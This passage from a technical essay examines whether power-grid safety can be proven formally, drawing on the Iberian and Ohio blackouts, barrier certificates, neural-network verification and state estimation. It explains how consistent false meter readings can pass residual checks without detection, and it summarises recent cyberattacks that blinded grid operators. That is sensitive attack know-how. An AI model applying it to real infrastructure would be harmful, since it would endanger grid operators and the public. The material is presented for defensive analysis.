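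The upper limit was itself also unsafe. Some plants had to stay connected only up to 435 kV, so they were free to disconnect while the grid was still within the limit. Europe's criteria for classifying incidents would not have helped either, because an overvoltage counts only after 30 seconds and Spain spent 16 seconds at more than 10 per cent above nominal, according to the section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The earlier oscillations met none of the criteria.

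N-1 analysis gave no warning of the blackout. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, all of that morning's coordination calculations showed the grid to be secure. Red Eléctrica (2025) maintains that the events went far beyond N-1, which is true if every disconnected plant is counted separately. But the first large loss was 355 MW behind a single transformer, and it may have partly caused the later ones. The British power cut of 2019 also raised the question of whether a fault includes the disconnections it causes.

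The world model was wrong in ways that are still hard to fix. Voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, but the panel's static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of the rise, even after months of study. Many relays measured voltages that the control room did not monitor, and some had settings that did not meet the requirements. Operators could barely observe small solar units. The panel could not explain the Badajoz disconnections in its factual report, and its final report still noted missing data on plants that disconnected before the blackout, as WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) records.

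A verifier could have helped most by refusing the day-ahead schedule, when there was still time to start another power station. It would have needed a specification that required enough fast reactive reserve, and a model that did not assume generators would fully comply with voltage-control requirements. Refusing to let staff reconnect lines would have been riskier, because the oscillations they were trying to damp also threatened the grid. The proof would have had to cover changes like the 500 MW reduction in output in advance, because that reduction was not a dispatch instruction that a gatekeeper could block.

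Alalem Albustami and Taha built a check of this kind. For each possible event, it computes the voltage at every plant's relay and compares the rise with the remaining margin. They tested it on an artificial grid of 2,000 nodes, adjusted to resemble Spain before the blackout. In a full simulation, a 708 MW reduction in renewable output separated the affected area from the rest of the grid after 19 seconds. When the same plants controlled voltage instead of keeping a fixed power factor, none disconnected.

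Their check screened 74 events in 220 seconds. It flagged the output reduction and all 33 events that caused further disconnections in simulation, along with 11 safe ones. This is fast enough for a control room, but the researchers knew the relay settings and voltages. On four other test grids, the check certified 110 of 185 events as safe when it had accurate measurements at the relays, and none when it had measurements only from the transmission network. A verifier using the data available in Spain would probably have had to reject every schedule. That would have shown how little anyone could prove about the grid, but it would not have helped staff choose a schedule.

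Better data would allow the necessary reserve to be calculated. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Alalem Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) gives a certificate that allows a relay's timer to start, provided the voltage then falls far enough to reset the timer before the plant disconnects. In one simulation, ten plants disconnected after a loss of demand, but all ten stayed connected when plants absorbed an extra 48 Mvar of reactive power. Across 108 events on four grids, the calculated actions prevented all 1,363 disconnections within the two seconds studied.

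Those simulations assumed that a relay resets as soon as the voltage falls below its trigger level. If the voltage must fall a further 2 per cent before the relay resets, this can affect the required reserve as much as the relay's delay does. If a sudden event pushes the voltage past the setting of a relay with no delay, like the one at Granada, no later action can prevent it from tripping, so the operator has to create enough margin beforehand.

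These findings change the case Dalrymple made in June 2025, when he cited the blackout to suggest that AI could help by timing battery charging better and keeping renewable plants from disturbing the frequency. The changes in renewable output that he suspected did contribute, but largely by removing reactive power absorption, and Iberia lost synchronism only after the cascade had begun. An AI system that managed only energy and frequency would have had little to correct until the final seconds. His general method could still apply, but the specification would have to cover voltages at the plants' relays.

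### Changes to the rules

In June 2025, Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, approved a new version of P.O. 7.4 that allows renewable plants to control voltage. The panel made 23 voluntary recommendations, 13 of them tied directly to the causes of the blackout. It wants generators to control voltage wherever possible, operators to automate their reactors, and Spain to apply the European range of 380 to 420 kV strictly.

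Red Eléctrica has also kept more gas-fired power stations running since the blackout, so fewer overvoltages would not by themselves show that the new rules work. A more direct test would compare each plant's reactive power with what the rules require, second by second, while the voltage is changing. The panel also recommends that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation. These investigations would reveal some wrong relay settings before the next emergency, and the corrected settings could go into the world model.

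## Proving that a controlled grid stays within limits over time

A dispatch verifier checks the grid at one moment, but the blackouts in South Australia and Spain developed over seconds and minutes, as one disconnection led to another. To rule out such a sequence, a proof has to cover the grid's behavior over time, including every controller that reacts and every relay that might open. Control engineers have methods for this, and some are already fast enough for a control room, but only on grids much smaller and simpler than a national one.

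### A grid as a hybrid system

Most of the time, frequency, voltages and rotor angles change smoothly, and differential equations describe them. When a relay disconnects a solar farm or an engineer connects a reactor, the equations themselves change at once. Engineers call a system that mixes smooth change with sudden switching a hybrid system. Its model has a list of modes, one for each combination of switch positions, and an equation for each mode q:

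dx/dt = f(q, x, u, w)

Here x is the state of the grid, u is what the controllers do and w is the disturbance, such as a change in demand. The model also has rules for when the grid jumps from one mode to another.

Suppose a relay disconnects a plant once its voltage has been too high for half a second. The model then needs a timer variable that runs while the voltage is too high and resets to zero when the voltage falls back below the limit. The dip counters in the South Australian wind turbines would be whole-number variables in the same model.

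As with the wind farms near their voltage thresholds, each relay doubles the number of modes. Most never occur, but a verifier has to establish which ones can. When a relay might or might not act, the verifier can merge both possibilities into one wider, less precise bound instead of following each separately. *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems* (2025) notes that model checking and theorem proving, which computer scientists developed for discrete systems, do not apply directly to hybrid models. It lists only a few methods that researchers have used to compute the possible behaviour of hybrid grids.

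### A proof about frequency

A model with one variable is enough to show how the proofs work. Let x be the difference between the frequency and 50 Hz. With 102 GVA·s of stored energy, the swing equation gives

4,080 dx/dt = −2,000x + w

The term −2,000x combines damping from consumers' motors with automatic response. Together they supply 2,000 MW for each hertz that the frequency falls. The disturbance w may vary in any way but never exceeds 900 MW in either direction.

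If the frequency starts at 50 Hz, it always stays within 0.45 Hz of that value. At 49.55 Hz, damping and response supply 900 MW, which cancels the largest possible loss, so the frequency cannot fall further. The same argument applies above 50 Hz. It covers every pattern of disturbance for an unlimited time and requires no simulation.

The function B(x) = x² − 0.45² is a barrier certificate for this claim. A barrier certificate is a function that is zero or negative at every permitted starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and cannot rise through zero as the grid's state changes. The certificate proves that the grid never reaches an unsafe state as long as disturbances stay within the stated range.

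A reachable set contains every state that the grid could be in at a given time. For this model, the set after t seconds is

|x| ≤ 0.45 (1 − e^(−t/2.04))

The frequency is therefore within 0.17 Hz of 50 Hz after one second and within 0.41 Hz after five. Computers can seldom find the exact set for a real grid, so they compute an over-approximation, a larger set that certainly contains it. If the larger set is within the limits, the grid is safe until that time. If it isn't, the grid may still be safe. For example, leaving out damping and response gives a valid bound of 1.1 Hz after five seconds, but a verifier that used that bound would reject a safe grid.

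Finding a Lyapunov function proves that the grid returns to its operating point after a disturbance. The function is lowest at that point and falls along every path towards it, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Here V = x² works, because without a disturbance dV/dt = −0.98x², which is negative everywhere except at 50 Hz.

The proof fails if damping and response together can supply at most 500 MW. They reach that maximum when the frequency is 0.25 Hz low, and a loss of 900 MW then leaves a shortfall of 400 MW. The frequency keeps falling by 0.1 Hz every second. About 11 seconds after the loss, it reaches 48.8 Hz and relays start to cut off consumers. A correct proof for this grid would cover disturbances of up to 500 MW.

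The argument also fails if the response is delayed. Suppose the response of 2,000 MW per hertz lags the frequency by two seconds. After a sudden loss of 900 MW, the frequency is 0.45 Hz low within about two seconds, but the grid is still reacting to the much smaller deviation of two seconds earlier, so it supplies only 18 MW. The frequency falls to 0.67 Hz below normal before it recovers. A longer proof that accounts for the recent past restores the limit of 0.45 Hz for delays of up to about 0.75 seconds. Delays of more than 3.2 seconds make the frequency swing more and more widely.

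### Reachable sets on a 39-node grid

Matthias Althoff's *Formal and compositional analysis of power systems using reachable sets* (2014) was an early application of reachable sets to grids. A compositional method bounds the behaviour of parts of a system separately and then combines the results, because the computation needed for one set covering the whole system grows quickly with the number of variables. *Beyond Binary Controllability* (2026) describes later studies that used reachable sets to estimate stability regions and to help design controllers for large networks.

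*Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues, 2026) made the calculation much faster by simplifying the model. It used a linear model, which a change of variables splits into independent movements, some of which die away steadily while others oscillate. As with the frequency bound above, the bound on each oscillation has an initial movement that shrinks and disturbances that add up to at most a fixed amount. The test grid had 39 nodes, five spinning generators, four grid-forming inverters and one grid-following inverter.

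In one test, demand changed by an uncertain amount, between 180 and 220 MW at one node and between 135 and 165 MW at another. Computing bounds on the grid's behaviour over six seconds took 0.096 seconds on a workstation. Detailed electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulations of 30 possible changes in demand took 384 seconds, and they cannot rule out a worse outcome from a change that wasn't simulated.

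The guarantee holds only for the linear model, which uses DC power flow, keeps voltages constant and contains no relays. The simulated frequencies mostly stayed within the computed bounds, but the frequency at the grid-following inverter left them for about 0.1 seconds just after the disturbance, because the linear model omits the inverter's phase-locked loop. A relay with no delay could react in that time. One remedy is to add uncertainty to a simple model until its reachable sets contain all the measurements. *Review on Set-Theoretic Methods for Safety Verification and Control of Power System* (2020) cites work that applied this idea to analogue circuits.

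### Stability regions

During a short circuit, a nearby generator speeds up because it can no longer deliver its power to the grid. If the fault lasts too long, the generator falls out of step and has to disconnect. The longest a fault can last without causing this is called the critical clearing time.

For one generator connected to a very large grid, a Lyapunov function gives this time. Let δ be the rotor's angle relative to the grid, δ₀ its normal value, Pmax the most power the connection can carry, and M a constant proportional to the generator's inertia. Then

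V = ½M (dδ/dt)² − Pmax (cos δ + δ sin δ₀)

The first term of V is the rotor's kinetic energy, and the second is the energy stored in its displacement. Damping makes V fall. The stored energy peaks at an angle of 180° − δ₀. If the rotor has not passed that angle and V is below the peak, the rotor returns to its normal angle, δ₀.

A generator running at full output through a connection that could carry twice as much has a normal angle of 30 degrees. If its rotor stores as much energy as the generator produces in four seconds, a fault that blocks all output raises V to the level of the rim after 0.21 seconds, so the generator provably survives any shorter fault. Protection cleared the fault from the 2019 British lightning strike in under 0.1 seconds.

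If the proof covered only half the depth of the bowl, it would guarantee survival for just 0.16 seconds. Mishra, Thorp and Centeno (2017) explain in *Estimating Relevant Portion of Stability Region* that if the estimated region is too small in some direction, engineers can only certify a shorter clearing time for disturbances in that direction. They reduced the problem by stretching the estimated region towards the path the grid takes during the fault.

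The simple energy function no longer works in general when lines lose power, so researchers used computers to search for a replacement. *Algorithmic construction of Lyapunov functions for power system stability analysis* (Anghel, Milano and Papachristodoulou, 2013) replaces each sine and cosine with new variables s and c, where s² + c² = 1, so that the equations become polynomials. An optimizer then searches for a Lyapunov function whose required properties can be proved by writing polynomials as sums of squares. Writing a polynomial this way proves that it is never negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)² + y².

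The result is easy to check, but the search grows rapidly with the number of variables. Without special structure, a polynomial of degree four in 10 variables needs a matrix with 66 rows and columns. With 100 variables, it needs 5,151 rows and columns, with 13 million different entries. *Maximal Positive Invariant Set Determination for Transient Stability Assessment in Power Systems* (2018) tests a related method on a single generator. *Geometry-based Estimation of Stability Region* (2015) offers a search that needs less computation, with matrices that grow in proportion to the number of nodes or lines. It replaces the sine for each line with linear bounds, which hold only within a stated range of angles.

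### Verifying neural networks

An AI system that runs a grid would probably contain neural networks, and researchers have verified some that were trained for grid tasks. Many of these networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is either on or off, like a generator in unit commitment. So a solver for mixed-integer programs can search for the input that produces the worst output, and its answer is exact if it finishes.

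Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, used this approach on networks that classify the state of a grid as safe or unsafe. They could determine a range of inputs to which a network gives the same label, and find small changes to an input that cause a wrong label. The largest grid they tested had 162 nodes.

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) verified neural networks that predict the cheapest dispatch under the DC model. Demand at each node ranged from 60 to 100 per cent of its maximum. They compared the largest violation of a generator's limits found in 100,000 sampled demands with the true worst case.

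| Test grid | Maximum total demand | Worst violation in samples | Proved worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 nodes | 6,254 MW | 52 MW | 271 MW |
| 118 nodes | 4,242 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW |
| 162 nodes | 7,239 MW | 228 MW | 1,563 MW |
| 300 nodes | 23,526 MW | 474 MW | 3,658 MW |

Sampling therefore missed most of the danger, which supports Dalrymple's argument against relying on tests. The proofs took about five minutes on average on a laptop, including preparation. The worst cases lay at the edges of the permitted demands, so Venzke and colleagues tried using the networks on a narrower range of demands than in training. For three of the grids, narrowing the range to 68–92 per cent cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size.

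Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, verified neural networks for the harder AC problem on grids of 57 to 793 nodes. They used a verifier called α,β-CROWN, which puts simple bounds on a network's output and divides the range of inputs when the bounds are too loose. They also penalised the worst provable violation during training.

They compared two designs. The first is a network that predicts every voltage. It was at least 6,780 times faster than an ordinary solver, and the verifier could check all of its limits, but its answers did not exactly match the demand at each node. The second is a network that predicts only the generators' settings. An ordinary power flow program then calculates the rest, which balances supply and demand exactly. But the verifier could not calculate bounds through that program, so it checked only the limits at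 the generators.

These certified bounds limit the size of violations, which is weaker than proving that none occur. For the neural networks that predict generator settings, the extra training cut the worst violation of generator voltage limits to at most 0.1 of nominal voltage, and to 0.0 on the 118-node grid. On a 400 kV grid, 0.1 is 40 kV, twice the gap between the nominal voltage and the usual upper limit.

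VNN-COMP, an annual neural-network verification competition that α,β-CROWN has won repeatedly, added an AC power flow benchmark called ML4ACOPF in 2023. The benchmark's networks include sines, cosines and products, which verifiers designed only for on/off units cannot handle.

For dispatch, an operator can avoid most of the difficulty of verifying a neural network by checking each of its answers instead, and using an ordinary optimizer when an answer fails the check. Verifying the network in advance matters more for controllers that must act within a second.

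Ammann doubts that a direct proof of stability will be feasible for a neural network controlling a power grid, and proposes neural certificates instead. An AI trains a second network to act as the Lyapunov function or barrier certificate. A verifier searches for states where the certificate fails, and training continues with those states until the verifier proves that none remain. *Calculating Domain of Attraction Boundary of Power Systems* (2026) cites several studies that used neural Lyapunov functions for microgrids, which are small grids that can run on their own.

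Learned certificates can also bound the probability that the grid ever reaches an unsafe state. Suppose a function of the grid's state is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and never rises on average as the state changes. If the function starts at 0.001, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.1 per cent. This is the kind of statement that Dalrymple wanted, although it also depends on the assumed probabilities of disturbances. The verifier still has to confirm the function's properties throughout the region, which becomes harder with each variable added to the model.

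### A backup that also needs a proof

A runtime monitor and a backup controller allow engineers to use a main controller that nobody can verify. Engineers first prove that the backup can keep the grid within limits from every state in some region. The monitor then repeatedly checks that the grid will still be in that region when the backup takes over, whatever the main controller does before the next check. If the monitor cannot confirm this, it switches to the backup immediately.

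Suppose the backup in the frequency model is the original controller, which keeps the frequency within 0.45 Hz of 50 Hz, and that it needs one second to take over. During that second, a 900 MW loss could lower the frequency by 0.22 Hz. A faulty main controller that also removed 500 MW of supply would increase the drop to 0.34 Hz. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup when the frequency is only 0.11 Hz low. NESO accepts deviations of 0.2 Hz in routine conditions, so the backup would often be in charge. If the backup could take over in a tenth of a second, the monitor could switch at 0.42 Hz instead.

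A grid can't safely stop when its dispatch software fails, as a factory robot usually can. Suppose the software stops sending instructions before the evening peak, while demand is rising by 3,000 MW per hour. With 900 MW of automatic response, the grid could cover the growing gap for 18 minutes, but even before then too little response would remain to cover the failure of a large power station. The fallback must therefore keep sending dispatch instructions, so it needs its own proof that the grid stays within limits.

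The gatekeeper could approve a new plan only if it comes with a continuation that has also been proven safe. Each half-hour's dispatch would include instructions for the half-hour after it, which generators and batteries would carry out automatically if no better plan arrived. There would then always be a safe plan to follow, as long as demand and equipment stayed within the proof's assumptions.

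If the fallback is the control-room staff, no theorem can guarantee what they will do. The proof would have to show that the grid stays safe until they can take over. In the example above, giving them 15 minutes would mean scheduling another 750 MW of increases in advance or holding that much extra reserve. Staff who rarely dispatched the grid themselves might need longer.

### Proofs written by AI

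AI has recently made one part of this work, formally verifying software, much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They cover 239 test programs and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, running on a mathematical model of a processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

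The same ability could remove much of the work of building a verifier for a grid. An AI could prove that the monitor's code does what its designers intended, or that a relay's software follows its published logic. It could also prove general theorems, such as that no relay will act if certain inequalities hold. Engineers would need each proof only once, before the system went into use. During operation, a computer would only have to check whether the latest measurements satisfy the inequalities.

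AI cannot prove a false statement, and it cannot work out an unrecorded relay setting from the laws of physics. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They write about software, which is an easier case because a chip's designers specify precisely what each instruction does. Nobody has a comparable description of all the inverters and relays on a national grid.

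### How much a verifier can check in time

The fourth premise holds for a single dispatch because computers can check the dispatch against the AC equations and every listed loss well before the next half-hour begins.

Engineers can verify a controller before installing it, so the time a proof takes matters less than the size of the model. The model is small enough for a battery that follows a simple rule with a known delay and maximum output. Neural networks that choose a dispatch can also be small enough to verify within minutes, but the proved violations of grid limits are often too large to accept. Any change to the controller's software would require a new proof.

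The premise remains unproven for a whole grid. Ajeyemi and colleagues' calculation was very fast, but it left out voltage and relays. If 14 relays were close enough to their settings that each might or might not act, there would be 16,384 combinations to check. At 0.096 seconds each, this would take 26 minutes on the same workstation, nearly the whole half-hour. A thousand workstations could cover only about ten more relays in the same time, far fewer than a national grid has.

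Proving that no relay acts at all is much easier, because the grid then stays in one mode. Alalem Albustami and Taha's check of relay margins, which was fast enough for a control room, works in a similar way. An operator who relied on such a proof would have to know the relay settings and keep voltages further from them, which may mean running more power stations.

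## Measuring the state of the grid, and false measurements

Every proof about a dispatch or a controller starts from the state of the grid at some moment. In Dalrymple's formula this is the condition A(x(t₀)). Frequency is easy to measure, but no instrument shows the full state, which is the voltage magnitude and angle at every node. Software estimates it from many readings, some late, noisy or wrong. If the estimate is wrong, a verifier can give a correct proof about a state the grid is not in.

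### From readings to a state

Let x be the state and z the list of meter readings. The power flow equations give the reading h(x) that each meter should show in state x, so z = h(x) + e, where e is the meters' errors. The usual method, weighted least squares, chooses the state that minimises

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of meter i's error, so accurate meters count for more. In the DC model, h(x) = Hx, where H is a table of numbers that depends only on the layout of the network and its lines' reactances. The best estimate is then

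x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a diagonal table of the weights 1/σᵢ². With the AC equations, software has to repeat a calculation like this until the answer settles, and sometimes it never does.

A grid is observable if the readings fit only one state. This takes at least as many independent readings as there are unknowns, which is 2N − 1 for a grid of N nodes under the AC equations. Further readings are redundant and let the software check meters against one another. Transmission networks usually have this redundancy, while many local networks have too few meters to be observable.

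Besides displaying the state estimate, operators use it as the input to contingency analysis, which tests the N-1 rule, and to optimal power flow with security limits, according to Kundur's lecture notes in *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*.

### Finding a faulty meter

In the earlier triangular network, node 1 supplies 120 MW and the town's own generator supplies 30 MW. The direct line carries its limit of 80 MW, and the other 40 MW flows through node 2. The DC model has two unknowns, the angles at nodes 1 and 2 relative to the town.

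Two line meters make this network observable, but any two readings fit some state, so a fault would go unnoticed. A meter on the third line adds a check, because the flow on the direct line must equal the sum of the other two flows. If it doesn't, one of the three meters is wrong, but we can't tell which. Adding a fourth meter, on node 1's output, lets us identify the faulty one.

Suppose each meter's error has a standard deviation of 2 MW, and the meter on the direct line is stuck at 50 MW. The other three meters happen to read exactly right.

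| Meter | True value | Reading | First estimate | Residual | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct line, 1 to 3 | 80 MW | 50 MW | 70 MW | −20 MW | 12.2 |
| Line 1 to 2 | 40 MW | 40 MW | 40 MW | 0 | 0 |
| Line 2 to 3 | 40 MW | 40 MW | 30 MW | +10 MW | 8.7 |
| Output of node 1 | 120 MW | 120 MW | 110 MW | +10 MW | 8.7 |

The residual is the reading minus the estimate. The squared residuals, divided by the squared standard deviation, add up to J = 150. If the meters had only ordinary Gaussian errors, J would follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom (four readings minus two unknowns) and would exceed 9.2 only 1% of the time. So at least one reading is bad. To find it, the software divides each residual by the standard deviation it would have if every meter had only ordinary errors, and removes the reading with the largest ratio. The other three readings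 then fit perfectly and give a flow of 80 MW on the direct line. A verifier using the first estimate would have found 10 MW of spare capacity on this line when it was already full.

The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed errors. At 9.2, software that runs every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day, but it would miss a 7 MW error in the direct-line meter if the other meters were exact. That error would shift the estimated flow by about 2 MW.

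### Errors that fit the model

The residual test checks whether the readings agree with one another. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011; first published in 2009) showed that false readings can pass this test if they are consistent with one another. Suppose the four meters read 70, 40, 30 and 110 MW. Accurate meters would show these values in another possible state of the network, so every residual is zero and the direct line appears to have 10 MW to spare.

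The general result takes one line of algebra. If the errors in the readings include a term Hc, for any shift c in the state, then

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

The estimate moves by c but every residual stays the same, so no residual threshold can detect the error. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that residual tests on the full AC model can fail in the same way. A runtime monitor that used the same readings would also miss the error.

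Random faults are very unlikely to line up like this, so the result matters mainly for deliberate attacks, which would be difficult. An attacker would have to know the network's layout and line impedances, and alter the right readings at the meters or on their way to the control centre. Liu and colleagues pointed out that the layout changes with daily maintenance and unexpected faults, normally only control centres have the current version, and many meters are inside protected substations. They also thought experienced operators might notice something odd.

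Later researchers often assumed these difficulties away. A review, *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), found that most studies assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the network, though some required only partial knowledge. *Blending Data and Physics Against False Data Injection Attack* (2022) says its assumptions "may not be practical in real-time operation" but keeps them to design a defence against the strongest attacker. Designing for the strongest attacker is sensible, but it does not show how likely an attack is.

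The most complete defence is to protect some of the meters. If the protected meters alone make the grid observable, no false state can fit all of them. Any two of the four meters are enough in the triangular network, but a real grid needs at least one protected meter for every unknown. Phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly using synchronised clocks, add redundancy where losing one ordinary meter would leave a gap, although someone could falsify their data too. Software can also check whether the estimate is plausible given forecasts and past states, or an operator can change the electrical properties of some lines so that false readings prepared for the old network no longer fit.

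### A wrong map of the network

All of these calculations assume that H is right. Software builds H from reports of which switches and circuit breakers are open, and one wrong report can do more damage than a wrong meter reading.

Suppose the line from node 1 to node 2 opens, but the software still shows it in service. All 120 MW now flows through the direct line, putting it 50 per cent over its limit. The four meters correctly read 120, 0, 0 and 120 MW. The software fits these readings to its old map and estimates 80, 40, 40 and 120 MW, the same values as before the line opened. The residuals are large, so the test raises an alarm, but the largest normalised residual is for the meter on the line from node 2 to node 3, even though that meter is accurate. Once the software removes it, the other three readings fit the old map perfectly, and the new estimate shows 120 MW on the line from node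 2 to node 3, which is actually carrying no power.

A meter on node 2's output would have shown that the readings still disagreed. According to Liu and colleagues, engineers had recognised by 1989 that some topology errors leave no trace in the residuals.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid and MISO, the regional operator, was supposed to watch for wider problems. American and Canadian investigators later reconstructed the events of that afternoon.

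| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results because its model shows a disconnected line as in service |
| 13:07 | An analyst has corrected the model and the results are good, but he forgets to turn automatic runs back on |
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generating unit, shuts down |
| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line, outside MISO's area, touches a tree and disconnects; MISO's model still shows it in service |
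| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 14:40 | MISO discovers that the estimator is not running and restarts it, but it cannot find a solution |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy loses a 345 kV line carrying 44 per cent of its rating |
| 15:32 | It loses a second, at 88 per cent |
| 15:41 | It loses a third, at 93 per cent; MISO's contingency analysis works again |
| 16:04 | MISO's tools are back in automatic operation |
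| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects and the cascade begins |

Both of MISO's failures were topology errors, meaning that its model of the grid was wrong about which lines were connected. At 15:09 an engineer suspected a problem with the Stuart–Atlanta line, but an operator mistakenly told him it was in service. The engineer spent the next 20 minutes trying to fit the readings to the incorrect model, until the operator telephoned a neighbouring control centre.

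FirstEnergy's meters kept sending valid data. Its operators did not know that their alarms had stopped, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was operating normally. When neighbouring companies called about disconnected lines, the operators dismissed them because their own screens did not show the disconnections. Computer staff restarted a failed server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but did not check with the control room.

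A verifier at MISO would have had no valid starting state for most of the afternoon, so it would have certified nothing. That would have been a useful warning if someone had acted on it. After the first 345 kV line failed at 15:05, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, and a working estimator could have revealed this. Investigators judged that by 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. Better information could therefore have helped during the roughly 40 minutes in between. It would not have saved the three lines, which were loaded within their ratings but failed because they touched overgrown trees.

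State estimators are far more reliable now. Texas RE, which monitors reliability on the Texas grid, reports that the operator's estimator reached a solution in more than 99.98 per cent of runs in 2025. However, the estimator can reach a solution that is wrong, and its most important measurements were available only 92.4 per cent of the time. Control rooms in the region also lost monitoring or control functions five times that year, for an average of 79 minutes. Across North America, NERC, which sets reliability standards, analysed 521 such events that companies reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019, or nearly eight a month.

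### Attacks on what operators can see

Recent attackers have used much cruder methods than the one Liu and colleagues described. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, someone attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes how the attacker disabled the units that pass measurements and commands between the farms and the local network operators. The farms kept generating, but the operators could no longer monitor or control them. The transmission operator saw no effect on the stability of the national grid, and analyses indicated that even losing all 30 farms' output would not have threatened it. On the same day, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data at a large heat and power plant.

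In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another attack from that day, at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attacker entered through a wind farm and reached the plant through a private mobile network that a local network operator used to communicate with equipment. The attack stopped a steam turbine, but customers kept their heat and electricity. The plant's owner first blamed the shutdown on a mistake by contractors who were working there. Investigators needed more than three months to reconstruct what had happened, partly because the attacker had destroyed a key device and the repairs had erased logs.

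Attackers have also falsified what operators in the United States see. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with other US agencies, describes attacks on industrial controllers in the energy and water sectors and in government services. The attackers manipulated data on operators' displays and disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so equipment could become unsafe without warning.

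None of this required a model of the grid, which suggests that operators should worry more about lost data and silenced alarms than about perfectly consistent false readings. Lost data is also easier for a verifier to handle, because the gap is obvious. The verifier has to allow for any output from zero to full at each farm that has stopped reporting. For 30 farms of 40 MW each, the range is 1,200 MW, nearly as much as the 1,320 MW that Great Britain allows for the loss of supply from a more common fault.

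### Proofs that cover every possible state

A verifier can use a set of possible grid states instead of one best estimate. If engineers can state the largest possible error of each meter, the set contains every state that fits all the readings within those limits. According to *Linear Programming Contractor for Interval Distribution State Estimation Using RDM Arithmetic* (2020), the true state is guaranteed to be in the set if the limits are correct. The verifier then has to prove that an action is safe for every state in the set.

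Suppose every meter in the triangular network is accurate to within 4 MW, and the readings are 80, 40, 40 and 120 MW. The true flow on the direct line is between 76 and 84 MW. To be sure of staying within the 80 MW limit, the operator has to plan for a flow 4 MW below it, which costs £300 an hour at the earlier prices. If the operator instead accepted a 1 per cent risk of exceeding the limit, and the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 MW, the margin would be 2.7 MW and would cost about £200 an hour.

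The set can also allow for meters that give completely false readings. The verifier then keeps every state that fits enough of the readings, without assuming which readings are true.

| False readings allowed, out of four | Possible flow on the direct line | Cost of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 76 to 84 MW | £300 an hour |
| Two | 72 to 88 MW | £600 an hour |
| Three | Any value | No margin is enough |

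Allowing for one false reading does not weaken the proof here because the four readings agree exactly. Three false readings can make the proof fail because they can agree on a false state. On a larger grid, a much smaller share of false readings may be enough. In simulations by Liu and colleagues on a 300-node test grid with 1,122 meters, changing one chosen part of the estimate by a specific amount took only ten false readings in most cases. A verifier that allowed for any ten false readings therefore could not limit the range of many voltage angles, however fast its computer. It would need some meters that engineers could show to be trustworthy.

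Computing the set can be slow even when no measurements are falsified. *Linear State Estimation in Presence of Bounded Uncertainties* (2025) compared methods for grids measured entirely by phasor measurement units, which make the equations linear. Calculating with ranges instead of single numbers gave fairly narrow bounds that almost always contained the actual voltages. Another method took 120 seconds on a five-node grid, and its estimates fell outside those bounds.

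Uncertainty about which lines are in service costs more than uncertainty about meter readings. If the verifier cannot determine whether the line from node 1 to node 2 is in service, it has to assume that the direct line may carry everything node 1 produces. The operator must then cap node 1 at 80 MW, the same cap that preventive N-1 security requires, at the same extra cost of £2,000 an hour. An operator who already pays for preventive security can therefore lose one line without noticing and still be within limits, but the grid may not withstand the next loss. FirstEnergy's operators were in that position after 15:05.

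## How well grid models have matched recorded events

Accurate measurements show the grid's current state, but a verifier also needs a model that predicts what the grid will do next. Engineers can test a model by simulating a past disturbance and comparing the result with recordings. These comparisons have repeatedly exposed serious errors, some of which have contributed to repeated disturbances.

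A model can fail to match the grid in four ways. It may contain a wrong parameter, such as a delay of one second instead of five. Its structure may be too simple for any choice of parameters to reproduce what the equipment does. It may leave out an element. Or a piece of equipment may have a hidden fault and not behave as designed. A blackout in western North America in 1996 involved all four.

### The western blackout of 1996

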